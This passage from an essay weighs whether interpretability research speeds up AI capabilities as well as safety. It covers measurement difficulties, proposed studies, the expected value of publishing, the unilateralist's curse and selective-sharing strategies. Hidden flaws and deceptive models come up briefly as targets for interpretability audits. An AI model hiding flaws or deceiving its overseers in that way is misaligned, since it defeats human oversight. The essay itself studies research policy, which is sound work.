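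This secrecy probably biases the record as well as shrinking it. A company has good reason to publish an audit in which interpretability tools found a flaw, because the audit makes it look careful. If the same tools cut its training costs by 5%, publishing that would help its competitors. We should therefore expect to see a larger share of the safety uses than of the capability uses. Goodfire is a partial exception, because it sells its methods and needs customers to know what those methods can do.

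Credit is hard to divide even when all the facts are public. When Gundlach and colleagues combined their changes, the total gain was 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Suppose two changes each make a model 3 times as efficient alone, but only 5 times as efficient together. Whichever engineers adopt first seems to contribute a factor of 3, and the other a factor of 1.7. If interpretability inspired one of them, its apparent contribution depends on the order of adoption, which may be accidental.

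The safety benefits of interpretability are hard to observe. If a company finds a hidden flaw, corrects the training data, and no accident follows, nobody can tell whether one would have happened otherwise. Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, but they would need to compare many models. Suppose 10% of new models cause a serious incident, and interpretability audits cut that to 5%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 430 audited models and 430 unaudited ones. Companies don't release nearly enough leading models for that, and researchers could not detect a fall in the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%.

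We also can't observe what 2026 would have been like if Anthropic had never hired an interpretability team. Comparing companies doesn't solve this, because those that invest heavily in interpretability also differ from the others in their leaders, models and caution. Comparing years has a similar problem, because computing power, data and the number of researchers have all grown along with the field.

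Small samples tend to miss the rare projects that matter most. If one interpretability project in 200 has a large effect on capabilities, a study of 50 random projects has a 78% chance of including none. Researchers would have to examine about 600 projects to be 95% sure of finding at least one. For the same reason, the alumni surveys tend to miss the few alumni who founded companies.

Finally, the people with the best information have a stake in the answer. Interpretability researchers at AI companies know how often their colleagues ask for help with training, but if they said it happened constantly, they would weaken the case for their own work as safety research. A start-up wants customers to believe that its tools improve models and donors to believe that they make models safer. Critics often work on research that competes with interpretability for funding. AE Studio, for example, prefers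 neglected approaches to alignment, and it took interpretability's popularity as a sign that researchers were stuck on a "local optimum". These interests don't make anyone's claims false, but they are a reason to give unsupported claims less weight.

### Studies that researchers could do

Interviews with the engineers who train leading models would be the most direct way to learn about capability externalities. Barnett suggests interviewing AI researchers to find out how much computation goes into failed experiments, which papers rarely report. Interviewers could also ask about the origin of ideas. They should start from a list of changes to a company's training recipe, because engineers relying on memory will favour the best stories. For each change, the interviewers would ask where the idea came from, what else the team was about to try, and how long it would have taken to find something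 as good.

The answers, combined with the measured gain from each change, would give a rough estimate of f_c·A. The interviewers should cover every large gain and only a sample of the small ones, because a few changes may account for most of the effect. They could ask the same questions about safety decisions, such as a delayed release, to estimate f_s. People are bad at remembering how they got an idea, so dated internal messages would be a useful check on their answers. Companies might agree if an outside group did the interviews and published only totals.

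Researchers could measure the rediscovery lag with dated forecasts. A team with an unpublished finding would deposit a description of it with a third party and ask forecasters when someone else will solve the same problem. The question must not reveal the finding, so it might ask when a design without attention will match a transformer on a certain recall test. Publishing the finding would end the experiment because others would stop looking, so the method suits findings that a team is keeping private anyway. When the study ends, there will be some findings that no one else will have rediscovered. These may be the ones that matter most, and leaving them out would make the average lag look too short.

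An outside auditor with access to a company's logs could add up the computing power and staff time that its safety and training teams each spend on interpretability, then check a random sample of uses to see whether they changed a decision. If training teams were the main users, the worry about faster iteration would no longer be speculation. Heavy use would not prove benefit, though, and a company that expected an audit could move a training project into its safety team. The audit would also miss anything that other companies learned from published papers.

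Randomised trials could compare the safety and capability benefits of a single tool. Experiments such as AuditBench already compare auditors with and without tools for inspecting a model's internals. A similar trial could give the same tools to a random half of a group of engineers trying to improve a model's arithmetic, and measure how many hours each half needs. Using AI agents would make this much cheaper, so a team could run hundreds of attempts. Such a trial could detect whether the tools speed up iteration, but not whether they inspire new architectures like H3, which people are unlikely to invent during a two-week experiment.

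A direct survey would cost the least. It should ask each specialist for separate estimates of the safety gain, the acceleration, and the harm from losing a month of preparation, as well as whether interpretability is net positive. Respondents who work at AI companies or depend on grants could answer anonymously. The averages would still be guesses, but we would learn where specialists disagree. If they gave similar figures for acceleration but very different ones for the harm from losing a month, better measurements of acceleration would do little to settle the dispute.

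## Acting when the sign is uncertain

Better surveys and interviews would take years, but a researcher with a finished result has to decide now whether to publish it. Publishing can be a mistake even if the result will probably do good. Suppose a finding has a 90% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 10% chance of doing 15 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.9 − 1.5, or −0.6. If it instead had a 90% chance of doing 1 unit of harm and a 10% chance of doing 15 units of good, its expected value would be +0.6, even though it would probably do harm.

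The first finding is worth publishing only if the chance of the bad outcome is below 1 in 16, or about 6%. If one colleague puts that chance at 5% and another at 10%, they would agree that the finding is probably good but disagree about publishing it.

Researchers' past publications won't settle the matter. Suppose a researcher thinks that either one in ten or one in a hundred of her findings is seriously harmful, and that the two rates are equally likely. Her next finding has a 5.5% chance of being harmful. After five harmless publications, the chance is still about 4.4%, and if the sixth is more fundamental than the others, the first five are even less informative. Hobbhahn and Chan note that the same is true of benefits. The arithmetic is the same if we replace "seriously harmful" with "a breakthrough for safety", so five disappointing projects are a poor reason to give up on interpretability.

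### A finding can't be withdrawn

A researcher can publish a withheld finding later but can't undo publication, because copies survive online and anyone who remembers the method can recreate it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, which helped start Britain's own bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but his colleagues still knew what he had told them.

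Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. In the 90/10 example, publishing now is worth −0.6 and never publishing is worth zero. Suppose a few trusted readers could determine in six months whether the finding is harmful, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. Waiting, and then publishing only if the finding is safe, is worth 0.81. If the readers would miss half of the harmful cases, waiting is worth only 0.06.

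Researchers have no reason to wait if they would learn nothing by waiting. This may be true of interpretability, because the uses of a basic insight may become clear only after many people have worked with it. Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where the planet warms while governments wait for better science. Similarly, a safety tool released after the first dangerous system may come too late to prevent the harm that system does. And waiting is no longer an option once another team publishes the same result.

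### The most optimistic person decides

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe what they call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own estimate of the common good. The step goes ahead if even one member thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

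In their model, each person estimates the value of releasing a finding with a random error that has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of thinking that release would do good. The chance that someone releases it grows as more people join the field, from about 50% with four people to 82% with ten, even though nobody is selfish or biased towards release.

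Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. People can share their information before deciding. They can also set a higher bar for acting, since anyone who is alone in wanting to release a finding should suspect that their estimate is too high. If true values vary as much as the errors do, a person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. Finally, people can defer to the group. At least one of five people acting separately would release the bad finding 58% of the time, but with a majority vote, they would release it 3% of the time. Cotra similarly asked 47 people whether they would rather stop her project.

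The curse also applies to vetoes. If each of five reviewers can veto publication, they will block a finding with a true value of +1 in 58% of cases, so reviewers should vote instead of holding individual vetoes.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the result depends on people acting naively on their first impressions. Suppose 15 researchers, whose impressions are each right 75% of the time, consider a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad. If each publishes after a favourable impression, someone will almost certainly publish the paper even if it is bad. If each instead treats the others' silence as evidence against the paper, each should publish only about 15% of the time after a favourable impression. The chance that someone publishes a bad paper then falls to 43%, but there is an 18% chance that nobody publishes a good one. A majority vote goes wrong less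 than 2% of the time, so consulting colleagues works much better than reasoning carefully alone.

A more basic objection is that people who defied their peers have often done a lot of good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, but reply that the curse may have done good by offsetting too much deference to authority. Science, they add, may no longer be too deferential, since it now gives prizes for being first. This makes the case for deferring stronger for interpretability researchers at universities than for those on the forums, where one participant in the 2023 debate thought people got too much credit for being cautious about capabilities.

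### Four responses

Hobbhahn and Chan would choose the audience for each finding according to its risk. From smallest to largest, the options are a private document for a few trusted people, a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum (where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment), a public preprint, and a major conference. They think most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a small community working on similar topics, so a small audience might preserve much of the safety gain. They advise caution by default, but tell beginners without a mentor not to worry much about a first project.

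This approach leaves out newcomers with few connections, brings in less criticism and does little for an academic's career. Each trusted reader could also release the finding. And secrecy can prevent people from discovering that a danger is small. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes researchers who found what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin that no antitoxin could stop. They withheld its genetic sequence, so fewer groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

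In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares proposes a closed network across organisations. Members would share findings freely with one another and promise not to pass them to outsiders or use them to advance capabilities. Soares accepts that closure slows research and would hinder the field's growth, and he thinks it far more important to keep direct capabilities research private. Lucius wants researchers to set up confidentiality agreements and lists of trusted organisations early, because doing so in a crisis would waste scarce time.

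Membership is a difficulty because much interpretability research takes place at companies that also build leading models. One participant noted that Anthropic had made no such promise. If Anthropic's researchers stay out, the network loses some of the best work, and if they join, they must withhold useful findings from their own colleagues. Soares himself described the plan as what he would do with "magic coordination powers".

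In the post on publication, Nanda cares more about which projects people choose than about who reads the results. He would still ask whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers without improving anyone's understanding of models, and the effects of the induction-head research are among the direct ones that concern him. But he thinks trying to trace indirect effects, such as someone building on a fundamental insight, is too hard and paralyses people. He would choose good projects, publish them and make them easy to build on. Another contributor, Richard, considers publication such a minor worry that he suspects objectors are following a moral rule rather than weighing consequences.

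Nanda's approach avoids the drawbacks of secrecy, and researchers can follow it. But leaving out an effect because it is hard to estimate treats it as zero. If most of the expected harm comes from rare insights that other people develop, his approach would leave out most of the harm. He does openly accept this risk for research on superposition, which he thinks is important enough to justify its capability externalities.

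Casper thinks it is often better not to do work that is too risky to publish. Secrets leak and others copy them, so he would rather people chose projects that are more robustly good. He allows exceptions, such as helping more cautious developers stay competitive, but wants the people who do risky work to have no financial stake in it. Nanda partly agrees, since he thinks most research that could directly cause harm if published isn't worth doing. Mckernon and Shovelain suggest looking for a safer topic, or a safer part of interpretability, before relying on selective sharing.

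Lewis and colleagues also recommend judging the hazard before the work starts. They warn that a late attempt at secrecy can draw attention to the information it is meant to hide. But abandoning a project gives up its safety benefit, and commercial researchers may do the work anyway with less care. Casper's rule also depends on foresight that interpretability researchers often lack.

### Which facts favour which response

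The break-even condition shows how much of this disagreement is about facts. The table uses invented numbers for one finding, adjusted for what others would have discovered anyway.

| | Safety gain | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | 0.05 points | 0.5 months |
| Share with a trusted group | 0.02 points | 0.05 months |
| Don't do the work | 0 | 0 |

Compared with private sharing, publishing adds 0.03 points of safety and 0.45 months of acceleration. Publishing is therefore best if a lost month raises the probability of catastrophe by less than about 0.067 points. Between 0.067 and 0.4 points, private sharing is best, and above 0.4 the researcher should drop the project. One commenter's guess, cited earlier, implies a range of about 0.01 to 0.2 points, which could favour either publishing or private sharing.

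Private sharing does well here because it preserves 40% of the safety gain but only 10% of the acceleration. If it preserved a smaller share of the safety gain than of the acceleration, it would never be the best choice. That could happen in two ways:

- The finding is a tool that improves only when thousands of people use it, as 1a3orn argued. If private sharing yields just 0.002 points of safety, the researcher should publish when a month costs less than 0.1 points and otherwise drop the project.
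- The group leaks. If private sharing causes 0.3 months of acceleration, the same threshold of 0.1 applies.

Casper's advice also looks better when the researcher has another project to work on. If that project is harmless and would add 0.01 points of safety, private sharing is best only when the loss from a month is between 0.067 and 0.2 points.

Someone who expects almost no acceleration from most findings, and doubts that anyone can spot the exceptions, has good reason to side with Nanda. Graded publication makes sense if dangerous findings are rare but recognisable. If they become common as the field succeeds, deciding case by case will be slow and error-prone, and Soares's permanent network makes more sense, provided its members keep their promises. Someone who thinks secrets usually leak should agree with Casper about dangerous findings, whatever they think about the rest.

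### Disagreements that facts may not settle

Suppose everyone accepts the table, but nobody knows whether a lost month subtracts 0.01 points or 0.2. A researcher who gives the two values equal weight uses the average, 0.105, and shares the finding privately. DiGiovanni would object to the equal weights. In *Cluelessness* (2026), he argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone understand the total consequences of their actions too coarsely to compare them. Publishing is better at one value and private sharing is better at the other. If every way of weighting the two values is arbitrary, he thinks the researcher has no impartial reason to prefer either option. She could still act on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion.

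One reply is that our best guesses are at least slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence of this for consequences on such a scale. *Beyond intervention and inaction* offers a different reply, comparing interpretability to early experiments by people who did not know that bacteria existed. On that view, the research helps us learn enough to make better judgements later. This argument supports doing the research more than publishing it, and an experiment that also speeds up AI does more than help us learn.

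People also disagree about whether to default to caution. Lewis and colleagues favor caution when a hazard is uncertain, because underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. This argument is convincing for a modified smallpox virus, where the worst outcome is far larger than any benefit of publishing, but less so for interpretability, since Hobbhahn and Chan expect very large benefits from a few findings as well as very large harms. Defaulting to caution could suppress a rare finding that would make deception detectable.

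Nanda's advice to ignore indirect effects is another way to act under ignorance, but he would have to apply it to benefits too. DiGiovanni suggests that people who set aside the consequences they are clueless about should arguably work on causes with nearer-term benefits. If a researcher ignores the possibility that her finding will lead to a new architecture, she seems to have little reason to count the possibility that it will expose a deceptive model ten years from now. Nanda could reply that the safety benefits are easier to foresee because researchers aim at them. This reply is reasonable for a probe that already detects a fault in today's models, but much less so for a general theory of superposition.
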